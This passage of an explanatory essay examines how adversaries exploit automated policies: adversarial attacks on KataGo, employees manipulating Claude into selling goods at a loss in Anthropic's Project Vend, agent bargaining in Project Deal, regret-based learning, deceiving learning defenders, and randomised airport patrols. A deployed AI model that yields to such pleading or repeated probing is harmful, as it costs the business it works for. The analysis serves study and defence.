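| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% |

Replaying the attack that prompted a defence isn't enough to judge whether the defence works. Each defence in the table completely or almost completely stopped the original adversary, but failed against one trained with that defence in place.

Tseng and colleagues found, encouragingly, that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. If researchers could find attacks using less compute, they might train a program on enough of them to make it safe. But the training would have to cover every important weakness, because an attacker could exploit any that remained.

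### What has improved since

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues described a network that alternates between the two designs. Using 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, they estimated that the ring attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% against a conventional network to 23.91% against theirs. Their network also played better in general. But the test used existing games, so it doesn't show how the network would do against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

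Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because its developers added examples by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in the empty points inside and outside them, and in the other groups involved in the fight, and examples can't cover every combination.

KataGo's developers released a new transformer-based network in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misjudgements in complicated fights. But testing whether the ring weakness is gone would require a newly trained adversary.

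### A shopkeeper that gave in

When a language-model agent buys and sells goods, its customers can write anything to it, and might get a better price by pleading, inventing a story or asking again.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early trial in which the company had its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop lost money, and Anthropic later recalled that mischievous employees had goaded the model into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

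These customers only had to discover which requests the shopkeeper gave in to and keep making them, without training an adversary for the purpose. The trial doesn't show how much of their success came from predicting the shopkeeper and how much from its poor business sense, because nobody compared customers who had learned its habits with customers who hadn't. The customers, as employees of an AI company, may also have been unusually good at finding such requests.

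The Decoder reported that newer models, better tools and more bureaucracy had made the shop profitable by the second phase, although it could still be manipulated and made legal errors. Because several things changed at once, the result doesn't show how much the newer models contributed. A shop can also make money overall while a few customers who know its weaknesses still buy goods below cost.

### Agents on both sides

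In *Project Deal*, Anthropic set up a week-long marketplace for its San Francisco employees, with Claude agents representing both buyers and sellers. One question was whether stronger models would have an advantage.

VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that agents acting for 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents closed about two more deals on average than Haiku agents. They also earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The average deal was worth about $22, so each difference is more than a tenth of the price.

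Project Deal is weaker evidence of exploitation than the Go results. There is no evidence in these figures that the Opus agents had studied how Haiku agents respond and built a strategy around it. They may just have bargained better with everyone. In Go, the adversary was a much weaker player than KataGo and won only because it had found a particular fault. Project Deal suggests that a more capable model is better protected in ordinary bargaining, but it doesn't test what happens when an opponent searches for that model's worst response.

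The participants did not clearly notice when a weaker model had put them at a disadvantage. Owners can repair or replace a policy only if they realise it is costing them money, and a loss of two or three dollars per deal is much easier to miss than a captured ring of stones in Go.

### How far the comparison with Go goes

Many businesses can build their agents on the same few language models, so a message that exploits one agent may also exploit another. Each business adds its own instructions, tools and limits, so the agents differ somewhat, but an attacker can still rent the underlying model and practise on it, much as Wang and colleagues' adversary practised on KataGo.

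Randomness in a model's answers offers little protection if customers can keep trying. Suppose an agent sells kettles that cost the shop $8, and it agrees to a price of $5 in 2% of attempts. A customer who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If a better model agrees only 0.1% of the time, this falls to about 10%, but the customer can raise it again by making more attempts or finding a message that works more often.

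A shop has defences that a Go program lacks. KataGo must make a move in every position, and one mistake can lose the whole game. The shop can refuse a sale, limit how often a customer may ask, or set a minimum price, as in the earlier kettle example. If ordinary software enforces the minimum price, the agent can't sell below it, however badly it bargains. But the agent could still make other concessions, such as refunding a kettle that was never broken, so the owner needs separate limits for those.

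Language models may also be easier to correct. KataGo needed many examples of rings and still failed on new ones, whereas a shopkeeper agent can be told in words never to give a discount because of an unverified story. If the agent applies that principle to new stories, one instruction could replace thousands of examples. The owner would have to test this with customers who know about the instruction and try to get around it.

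## Can learning, randomising or secrecy protect an automated policy?

Retraining helped KataGo and the simulated pricing programs against known attacks, but each new version stayed fixed until the next update, and new attacks often worked. An owner can let a program keep learning during use, so that opponents never face a fixed policy. The owner can also randomise the program's choices or keep its workings secret.

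### Regret and swap regret

A learning program's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by repeating the single best action throughout. Suppose a shop's software chooses the window display each week, and it shows kettles for five cold weeks and toasters for five warm ones. The table shows what each display would have earned.

| | Kettles | Toasters | Fans | Software's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
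| Each cold week | $300 | $100 | $0 | Kettles |
| Each warm week | $0 | $100 | $200 | Toasters |
| All ten weeks | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 in total |

No single display would have earned more than $1,500, so the software has no regret. But it would have earned $2,500, $500 more than it did, by displaying fans every time it displayed toasters. That $500 is its *swap regret*, the most it could have gained by consistently replacing some of its actions with others.

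If the program takes action aₜ in round t, and action a would have earned uₜ(a) in that round, then:

regret = max over a of Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

swap regret = max over f of Σ uₜ(f(aₜ)) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

Here f is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action, which may be the action itself.

A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose average regret per round shrinks to zero or less in the long run, whatever the opponent does. A *no-swap-regret learner* does the same for swap regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes Exponential Weights, a standard no-regret method that picks actions at random and raises the odds of those that would have done well so far. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret per round is at most about 0.21 over 100 rounds and 0.021 over 10,000.

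The randomness is essential. If an opponent can predict every choice a learner makes, it can arrange for that choice to earn 0 and all the others to earn 1. The learner then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least half a point a round on average.

No-regret learning is a very good defence in zero-sum games. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an opponent can't average more than the value of the game against a no-regret learner in the long run. The value of matching pennies is zero, so the opponent wins practically nothing per round. They also show that in any game where the learner has only two actions, the opponent can't average more than its Stackelberg value.

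### Training the learner, then switching

An opponent can sometimes do better when there are three or more actions and the players' interests partly coincide. Many no-regret learners, including Exponential Weights, are *mean-based*, which means that once one action's total payoff is clearly the highest, they nearly always take that action. Although they choose at random, anyone who knows the past payoffs can then predict their next choice.

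In an example from Deng and colleagues, the opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column. The opponent's payoff comes first, and 0.01 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2 a round. If the opponent commits to Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than zero. The opponent's Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

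Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always picks the column with the highest running total, and ignore the first round, when all three totals are tied.

| Rounds played | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Right |
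| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | (game over) |

The learner plays Right for the last 495 rounds because Middle's total is still too low after the first half. The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds, for a total of 990. That averages almost 1 a round over the whole game, although the game's Stackelberg value is zero.

The learner finishes with zero. No fixed column would have earned more, so the learner has no regret. But Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 495 rounds in which the learner chose Right, so the learner's swap regret is 495.

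In this game, the learner earns zero, the same as if the opponent had committed to its best fixed odds. Other learners can lose by being manipulable. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites a result on auctions in which a seller can take everything that a bidder using a manipulable algorithm would have gained. It also cites work on contracts in which both sides benefit when one uses a manipulable learner, so the weakness isn't always worth removing.

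### A separate record for each action

A no-swap-regret learner would have escaped the trap. Hartline explains that when such a learner switches to Right, it starts a new record of how the alternatives would have done in the rounds when it played Right. Since the opponent is now playing Bottom, Middle soon looks better than Right, so the learner switches to Middle and the opponent starts losing 2 a round.

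A program can keep its average swap regret low by running a separate no-regret learner for each action and combining their recommendations, but it then learns more slowly. Under Hartline's bounds, a program choosing among 15 prices needs 15 times as many rounds to guarantee a given level of average swap regret as to guarantee the same level of average ordinary regret.

Deng and colleagues prove that over T rounds, an opponent can earn no more than VT + o(T) in total against a no-swap-regret learner, where V is the opponent's Stackelberg value and o(T) is an amount that becomes negligible compared with T as T grows. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse, that if a learning algorithm can end up with swap regret R, an opponent in some game earns at least VT + R/2 in total. A learner therefore needs low swap regret to be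 protected in every game of this basic kind, although one that plays only a particular game may be safe without it.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem caps the opponent's earnings at about the Stackelberg value, but that value can be large. Anna, the seller who led Ben's pricing program to charge $9.99, did it with fixed odds. A no-swap-regret learner would have ended up at the same price, because $9.99 was Ben's best response to those odds.

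Learning can also be slow to protect a policy. In an example from Hartline, the opponent has a Stackelberg value of zero but gains 1 in each round that the learner makes a certain mistake. If the mistake lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.01, a learner whose average swap regret is still 0.005 may be making it half the time, which gives the opponent 0.5 a round on average. An owner who looks only at the program's own losses would hardly notice.

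A learner must meet stronger conditions when it has private information, such as what an item is worth to it. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret learner for each possible value isn't enough, and they define a stricter form of swap regret that is sufficient. Hartline adds that stronger conditions are also necessary in games with several moves in sequence. These features are common in ordinary business, since buyers know their own budgets and bargaining usually takes more than one offer.

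No learning algorithm is best against every opponent. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that in some games, another algorithm does at least as well as Exponential Weights against every possible opponent and much better against some. No algorithm has this advantage over a no-swap-regret learner. An owner who has some idea of what the opponent wants may be able to do better still. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) gives an efficient way to find the best no-regret algorithm for a given set of likely opponents, even if the opponent will know which algorithm the owner has chosen.

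### Attackers who hide what they want

Some programs learn what the other side wants so that they can commit to the best policy against it. A clever opponent can mislead them about what it wants, just as the student in the quiz game could act like someone who never studies.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a defender with one guard and two targets. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 at target A or 1 at target B. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three-quarters of the time and B the rest. Each target is then worth 0.75 to the attacker on average, and the defender loses 0.25.

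Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender infers that the targets are equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly between them. The attacker then attacks A and gains 1.5 on average, while the defender's loss doubles to 0.5.

Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this type, the attacker can always do best with a lie that makes the defender play its maximin strategy, which is safest against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have worked out that strategy without learning anything about the attacker. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) extend the analysis to Stackelberg games in general and show that the follower can always compute the most profitable lie, or one almost as good, in a reasonable time. In one of their examples, a follower who would get 0.1 by being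 honest gets 1 by lying.

The defender can respond by sometimes choosing a strategy that looks suboptimal. If it guards B 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker who pretends to value both targets equally has to attack B to keep up the pretence, and gains only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 from being honest. Gan and colleagues give a method for finding the best policy of this kind when the defender can list the possible types of attacker. They also propose a simpler policy that adds some randomness to the outcome, weighted towards what the defender prefers.

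In the paper's randomly generated games, the defender usually lost little by ignoring the possibility of deception. The loss was much larger when the attacker could plausibly claim to want whatever hurt the defender most, but the best policy sometimes recovered almost all of it. The analysis assumes that the attacker never drops the pretence. An attacker who dropped it for a single large attack could do more damage.

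### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

A computer can draw a fresh random number for every decision without getting tired or falling into a routine. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to plan patrols this way since August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) reports that ARMOR randomises the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals.

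ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the police commit to odds. An attacker may learn these odds by watching for weeks but can't see the next day's draw. The odds needn't be equal, just as the defender with one guard should protect the more tempting target more often. USC Viterbi, the engineering school where researchers developed the program, describes a blank schedule with a "randomize" button that fills in times and places, giving the same overall coverage as a conventional schedule.

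Security Management's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008) reports that under the old schedules, the police often moved checkpoints predictably from week to week. The officers' discretion had also created a pattern. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reports that officers searched airport employees more often after ARMOR took away much of their freedom to choose which cars to search. "Employees weren't used to being searched," said James Butts, who was in charge of law enforcement at the airport. An attacker with a staff pass could have exploited the officers' tendency to search employees less often.

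It is hard to tell how much safer ARMOR made the airport. Attacks on airports are so rare that a few years without one prove very little, and the police can't easily count the people who gave up on an attack after seeing the patrols.

### When mixing costs too much

Randomising works well at the airport partly because one checkpoint is about as easy to run as another. It is less useful when the alternatives differ greatly in value.

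Suppose the kettle shop sends $1,000 in cash to the bank each week by one of two routes, and a thief waits on one of them. If the shop always takes the short route, the thief learns this and steals $1,000 a week. If it tosses a coin to choose the route, it loses an average of $500 a week to theft, plus half the extra cost of the long route. When the long route costs $100 more, the weekly total is $550, so randomising is well worth it. When the long route costs $1,200 more, the total is $1,100, and the shop would lose less by always taking the short route, even though it would be robbed every week. No other odds would help in that case, because each trip by the long route costs more than the robbery it avoids.

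Randomising therefore helps only if the better action's advantage is smaller than what the policy could lose to an opponent who predicts it. A robotaxi deciding whether to brake for a pedestrian has no acceptable second option to include in a random choice, and neither does a chess program with only one move that avoids defeat.

### Opponents who can keep trying

An opponent who can test a policy many times can also average out its randomness. Suppose an online marketplace shows sellers a fraud score for each listing, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to stop dishonest sellers from finding out which wording lowers the score. A seller wants to compare two wordings whose true scores differ by 2 points. Testing each wording once gives the seller almost no information, because the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 14 points. After 400 tests of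 each, the noise in the difference between the averages is only about 0.7 points, and the seller can be fairly sure which wording scores lower.

The same method works on an image recogniser that randomly alters each picture before classifying it. An attacker who can run the recogniser privately can search for a doctored picture that succeeds on average across many random draws, without predicting any single draw.

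The marketplace could draw the noise once for each listing and keep it fixed, so that repeating a test reveals nothing new. But then the listing's score is no longer random, so a seller who finds a wording that works can keep using it. Limiting the number of tests is a better remedy if sellers can't easily open new accounts.

Airport patrols are less exposed to this problem. Watching them reveals only the odds of being stopped. To find out whether a particular car will get through, a smuggler has to drive it to the airport and risk arrest. A customer can usually send a shop's agent a hundred messages without risking anything.

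### Hiding a program's records

The owner of a learning program can hide the records it learns from. Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, studies a firm whose Q-learning program deals with a long series of customers, who each appear once and choose what is best for them. He calls the program transparent if customers can see its inputs, including its past actions and profits, and opaque if they can't.

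In his example, customers with a faulty product can either return it or ask the retailer to repair it. The program decides whether to provide good service in-house or outsource it to a cheaper, worse provider. In normal economic conditions, the payoffs are as follows, with the retailer's first.

| | Customer asks for a repair | Customer returns the product |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
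| Poor service | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If customers can see the records, they can work out which service the program currently rates higher. If it is poor service, they return their products and the retailer gets 1. The program occasionally tries good service, but customers who notice signs of it attribute them to chance and return their products anyway. The trial earns 0, so the program still rates poor service higher and can remain stuck with it.

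Hiding the records changes what customers do. In some economic conditions the retailer always does best with good service, and in others with poor service. Customers who can't tell which conditions apply have to judge by the signs of quality they can see. When the program tries good service, they ask for repairs and the retailer gets 2. The program learns to provide good service, and each customer's payoff rises from 1 to 3.

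Waizmann proves that in the long run, an opaque program does at least as well as a transparent one when the signs of its current action are accurate enough. Customers also gain in many cases, though not all. If they could see the program's current action perfectly, hiding its records would make no difference.

This secrecy is narrow, because customers still know the program's design and settings, and they need a good view of what it is doing now. They deal with it only once, so they have no reason to mislead it. The result supports keeping a firm's records private, but doesn't show that secrecy would stop a rival who returns every day to test the program.

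### What behaviour gives away

A rival can often exploit a policy without seeing its code. The two Norwegian traders worked out Timber Hill's rule from its prices, and the simulated attacker mapped a rival's pricing program by trying different prices. Hiding which learning algorithm a program uses may not help much either. Deng and colleagues stress that playing Top and then Bottom works against any mean-based learner, so the opponent doesn't need to know which one it faces.

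Behaviour can also reveal what the owner is willing to pay. Hartline describes a method that uses advertisers' bids in repeated online auctions to estimate how much they value a click. The analyst assumes that the bidder has little regret and calculates how many clicks other bids would have won and what they would have cost. If a higher bid would have won 100 more clicks for an extra $200, a bidder with no regret must value a click at $2 or less. If a lower bid would have lost 100 clicks and saved $150, a click must be worth at least $1.50 to that bidder. Allowing for some regret widens the range.

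The calculation requires the auction's rules and everybody's bids. Competitors may not have these, but the platform that runs the auction does, and it may profit from knowing how much more its advertisers would pay.

Secrecy also has a downside for the public. If an algorithm refuses someone a loan or selects them for a search, they can't challenge its rule without knowing what it is. Outside experts can't check a secret rule for mistakes or unfair treatment. These are stronger objections to hiding a bank's lending criteria than to hiding a shop's sales records.

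The owner can often satisfy the public's demand for openness without revealing much that would help someone exploit the policy. An airport can announce that it searches cars at random, and publish the odds, while keeping the next day's schedule secret. The retailer in Waizmann's example can publish how its program learns without revealing its records. Publishing the rule is riskier for an owner whose policy is safe only because nobody has understood it yet, as Timber Hill's was.

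### Where a person is needed

Software can update its estimates, draw random numbers and keep records confidential without anyone approving each decision. But people must first choose a suitable learning algorithm, decide what the program may leave to chance and limit how often strangers can test it.

Having a person watch each decision wouldn't necessarily expose a deceptive attacker. Gan and colleagues point out that an attacker who consistently acts as if both targets were equally valuable looks exactly like one who believes it. A guard studying the same behaviour would be fooled too. A guard told by an informant that the attacker wanted target A could do better, but only because of that information, which the owner could also give to the program.

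Sometimes such information arrives too late to put into the software, so ARMOR lets officers adjust or override its schedule, for example when local conditions make a checkpoint impractical. Each change could bring back some of the old habits. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR protection* that the program therefore warns officers when their overrides appear to be making the patrols less random.

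## Are people harder to predict than machines?

A program that draws a new random number for every choice is harder to predict than a person, because people who try to act randomly usually leave patterns. But many automated policies don't randomise, and a person may be harder to predict than those. Much depends on how many of the person's choices an opponent has seen and what the person knows that the opponent doesn't.

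### Guessing machines and card games

In 1953, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that played a form of matching pennies against people. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains that the machine secretly predicted whether the player would move a lever left or right. The machine scored a point if it predicted correctly, and otherwise the player did.

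The machine recorded patterns in the player's choices and based its predictions on them. If a player usually switched sides after losing a point, for example, the machine could predict a switch after the next loss.

David Hagelbarger built a similar penny-matching machine at Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company. The abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* motivates the work by suggesting that a computer that adjusted to its surroundings might be valuable to the telephone industry, which served many people whose needs kept changing.

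People who make up random sequences tend to switch between options too often. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, call the experimental evidence for this overwhelming and cite a 1972 review by the psychologist W. A. Wagenaar. Ten tosses of a fair coin have a 46% chance of landing on the same side at least four times in a row, but someone inventing ten tosses may leave out such a run because it doesn't look random.

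Walker and Wooders also reanalysed a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of people played a card game for 105 rounds. In each round, both players chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker, and the winner got five cents. The safe strategy was to play the joker at random 40% of the time. The players' rates ranged from 16% to 72%. The order of jokers and other cards failed a test of randomness for 15 of the 50 players, when chance alone would have produced two or three failures. Thirteen of the 15 had switched between jokers and other cards too often.

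The player who chose the joker 72% of the time had an opponent who made little use of this bias. The opponent played the joker in only 35 of the 105 rounds and won 29 of those, but won only 15 of the other 70. People can therefore fail to exploit a bias in a human opponent that a simple program would find by counting.

### Rock, paper, scissors

People can choose each action about equally often and still be predictable. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) put 360 students into groups of six. Each student played 300 rounds for cash against randomly chosen members of their group. Apart from one group whose members rarely changed their move, the students chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, which is close to the safe strategy of one third each.

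But their choices depended on the result of the previous round. Students who won were more likely to repeat their move than to switch to either of the others. In four of the five versions of the game, which differed in how much a win paid, students who lost tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's. For example, someone whose rock had just lost to paper was most likely to play scissors next.

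An opponent who knows these habits can exploit them. After beating someone's rock with paper, the opponent should expect scissors and play rock. After losing to someone's paper, the opponent should expect paper again and play scissors. The students had little opportunity to do this, because they had only a one-in-five chance of meeting the same person again in the next round.

The habits also made each group's choices drift from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. A full cycle took about 32 to 56 rounds on average, depending on the payoffs. The drift was slightly faster in the second half of the session, so practice had not removed it.

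This describes how people play without explaining why. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review of such research, notes that nobody has worked out how these habits develop as people learn. The habits might change quickly if someone kept losing to the same opponent.

### Tennis serves

Professional athletes have more practice than students, and more money at stake. A tennis player can serve to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to anticipate which. If serves to the left win more points, the server should use them more often, and the receiver should guard that side more. When both play well, serves in either direction win points equally often. As in matching pennies, the order of the serves should also be random.

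Walker and Wooders studied 3,026 first serves from ten important men's tennis matches. They split each match by server and side of the court, which gave 40 groups of serves. Success rates differed significantly between the two serve directions in only one group, when chance alone would have produced about two. But the players switched direction more often than they would have if they had chosen at random.

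*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) confirmed that tennis players switch serve direction too often, using a much larger dataset of ball-tracking records for nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. The correlation between the directions of consecutive first serves averaged −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. For players who serve to each side equally often, this means switching about 54% of the time for men and 58% for women, compared with 50% if they served randomly. Higher-ranked men came closer to random serving, but ranking made no difference among women.

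Servers who switch direction more often than chance may not be making a mistake. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a receiver may return a serve better after just receiving one in the same place. A server who allows for this will switch more than half the time, and the receiver may gain nothing by expecting the switch.

Anderson and colleagues found a more serious weakness. They counted serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction and allowed for the score and the two previous first serves. They calculated what a server could gain by always choosing the direction most likely to win. Rafael Nadal was winning 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and this strategy would have raised that to 91.5%. Small improvements on each point add up over a game, so raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the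 chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%.

The weakness was in how the receivers defended. Gauriot and colleagues explain that the receiver's choices should make every serve direction equally successful. Some of the world's best players were therefore leaving openings that other top players failed to use. Anderson and colleagues expect that the gains from using these openings would not last, because receivers would notice such a predictable server and adapt.

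Top players also change their habits at important moments. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) studied ten of the best servers in men's tennis and found that eight tended to save their better serves for points that could decide a game. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe served to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time from one side of the court. At 30–40, when Borg was one point from winning the game, McEnroe did so only 20% of the time. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving towards his backhand side before McEnroe had served.

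McEnroe's serve choices look random when all the points are counted together, but not when they are separated by score. Saving a good serve can still make sense, since a receiver who sees it often may learn to return it, but the receiver then knows when to expect it.

### Penalty kicks

Footballers seem to randomise better. *Data*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, summarises how often kickers scored in 1,417 penalties.

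| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker aims right | 93% | 70% |

Based on these figures, kickers would score less often if they were predictable. A kicker who always aims right will score 70% of the time once goalkeepers know it, and one who always aims left will score 58%. A kicker who chooses sides at random, aiming left 38% of the time, will score about 80% of the time whatever the goalkeeper does.

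In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied penalty kicks in professional soccer and found that each player's success rate was about the same for every direction, and that players' choices didn't depend on their earlier ones. He later found the same for Diego Maradona's career penalties, according to Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021).

Small samples make such results hard to interpret. Gauriot and colleagues note that Palacios-Huerta studied 22 kickers who had each taken at least 30 penalties over five years, usually against different goalkeepers. With 30 kicks, a kicker who aimed left 60% of the time would be hard to tell from one who did so half the time. But goalkeepers face the same difficulty, so in practice they may not be able to exploit a kicker's slight bias.

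It is also unclear whether this skill carries over to other tasks. One experiment found that professional footballers randomised well in unfamiliar laboratory games. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, report that a later attempt with footballers and poker players failed to reproduce the result. So a manager who bargains unpredictably may still choose predictable patrol routes.

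### Baseball pitches and American football plays

Kovash and Levitt suspected that studies of other sports had missed patterns because they had too little data. They examined more than three million baseball pitches and 127,885 American football plays.

A pitcher's choice depends on the batter, the score and other circumstances, so a pattern in the pitches might only reflect changes in those circumstances. Kovash and Levitt therefore compared occasions when the same pitcher faced the same batter at the same stage and had already thrown the same pitches in a different order. A fastball was 4.1 percentage points less likely if the last pitch had also been a fastball. About 65% of all pitches were fastballs, so a batter who knew about this pattern would still be very unsure what was coming.

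Football teams had a stronger habit of switching between passing and running. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to pass if they had passed on the previous play. The tendency to switch rose to 14.5 points after an unsuccessful play and fell to 2.5 after a successful one. Like the students playing rock-paper-scissors, coaches were more likely to abandon a choice that had just failed.

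Kovash and Levitt estimated that a defence could save about one point a game by exploiting this habit, enough for half a win a season. That looks much too high. They assumed that a play gains 4.5 yards on average, half as much if the defence is certain and right about what is coming, and one and a half times as much if it is certain and wrong. They also assumed that 60% of plays after a pass are runs. On those assumptions, the defence saves 0.09 yards a play, half the 0.18 yards they report.

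If a team passes and runs equally often overall, a difference of 10 percentage points between plays after a pass and plays after a run means it runs about 55% of the time after a pass, rather than 60%. The saving then falls to about 0.02 yards a play, or an eighth of a point a game, because a defence that prepares for a run loses most of the benefit by giving up extra yards on the 45% of plays that are passes.

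These professionals have detectable habits, but finding them took tens of thousands of plays and exploiting them would gain little. Exploiting Timber Hill's program, which raised its prices after every small purchase, took less data.

### Training a program to steer people

An opponent who can influence what people experience may do much better than one who only watches them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of them performing a task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network, and tested the adversary on new people.

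In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, with the goal of making people prefer one square, the target. Each square had to pay exactly 25 times over the task, so the adversary couldn't make the target pay more often than the other. The 157 participants still chose the target 70% of the time.

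The adversary first used some of the target's rewards to attract people to it. Once a person settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. Those rewards counted towards the 25, but the person never saw them. Some people tended to go back to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

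Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind many of the pricing programs described earlier. This adversary made the Q-learning program choose the target 73% of the time, so people were about as easy to steer as this simple program. But each adversary relied on its opponent's habits. The one trained to steer people achieved only 55% against Q-learning, and the one trained on Q-learning achieved only 58% against the imitation of people. If a person had replaced the program, an opponent would have had to train a new adversary, but could still have steered the person's choices.

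The second task tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose when the rare symbols appeared but not how many there were, and it received no information about each person's responses. People made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary set the order and 9.5 when the order was random.

In the third task, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply once people trusted it, and paid back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. A second adversary, trained to equalise both sides'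 earnings, reduced the gap between them.

These participants played for small sums and had no particular reason to suspect that a program was manipulating them. People who suspected it might have resisted better. In the first two tasks, the adversary also controlled the rewards or the order of events, which few commercial rivals can do. In the trust game, the adversary needed no such control, and a dishonest supplier could use the same approach.

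### Reasons an opponent can't see

A person may know something that the program doesn't, and an opponent who doesn't know it either can't easily predict what the person will do. This is a reason to allow human discretion even if people don't act randomly.

Suppose the rival in the earlier kettle example lists a kettle at $5 to make the shop's program cut its price. The shop's manager has just heard from a supplier that the rival is buying up kettles, and refuses to match the price. This surprises the rival, who doesn't know about the conversation, but someone who had overheard it might have predicted the refusal. The manager's decision is unpredictable only to people who lack that information, unlike a fair coin toss, which nobody could have predicted.

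Both private information and a random draw can make a decision harder to foresee, but only private information can also improve it. If the program ignored one price cut in five at random, it would ignore genuine offers as often as traps, and four traps in five would still work. The manager can use private information to refuse the trap and go on matching genuine offers.

The owner could give the same information to the program, as with the informant's tip to the guard. A person has a lasting advantage only where the relevant facts are hard to list in advance or to encode for software. Kovash and Levitt mention the influence of a pitcher's tiredness and wind direction, which their data did not record. The pitcher can feel a sore arm without having decided beforehand that it should affect the next pitch.

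The manager's openness to new reasons is also a weakness. The rival could ask a friend to call the manager with a false story, just as an opponent can feed a program a false price. This would not work against a fixed rule that doesn't use information from phone calls.

### Few decisions to learn from

An opponent may also see too few of a person's decisions to learn the pattern. A footballer may take years to be involved in 30 penalties, while a pricing program that acts every five minutes makes 30 decisions in two and a half hours. What opponents learn about the program also stays true if it is frozen.

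Managers who make a decision only rarely are hard to predict because opponents have few decisions to study. A program that chose one supplier a year would be just as hard to predict from its decisions alone, provided that opponents couldn't get a copy to practise on. People do have an advantage over widely available software, because opponents can't get a copy of a person.

Acting rarely does little to protect a person whose habits are common, because an opponent can learn those habits by studying other people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their first adversary on records of 484 people and then used it on new people. It tracked each new person's choices during the task, but the adversary in the self-control task worked without doing so.

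People with unusual habits are harder to predict for an opponent who knows only how people behave on average. O'Neill's players varied so much in how often they chose the joker that such an opponent would have misjudged many of them. An organisation that rotates decisions among several people might benefit from such differences, unless training or office custom has taught them all to respond alike.

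### How to test the value of discretion

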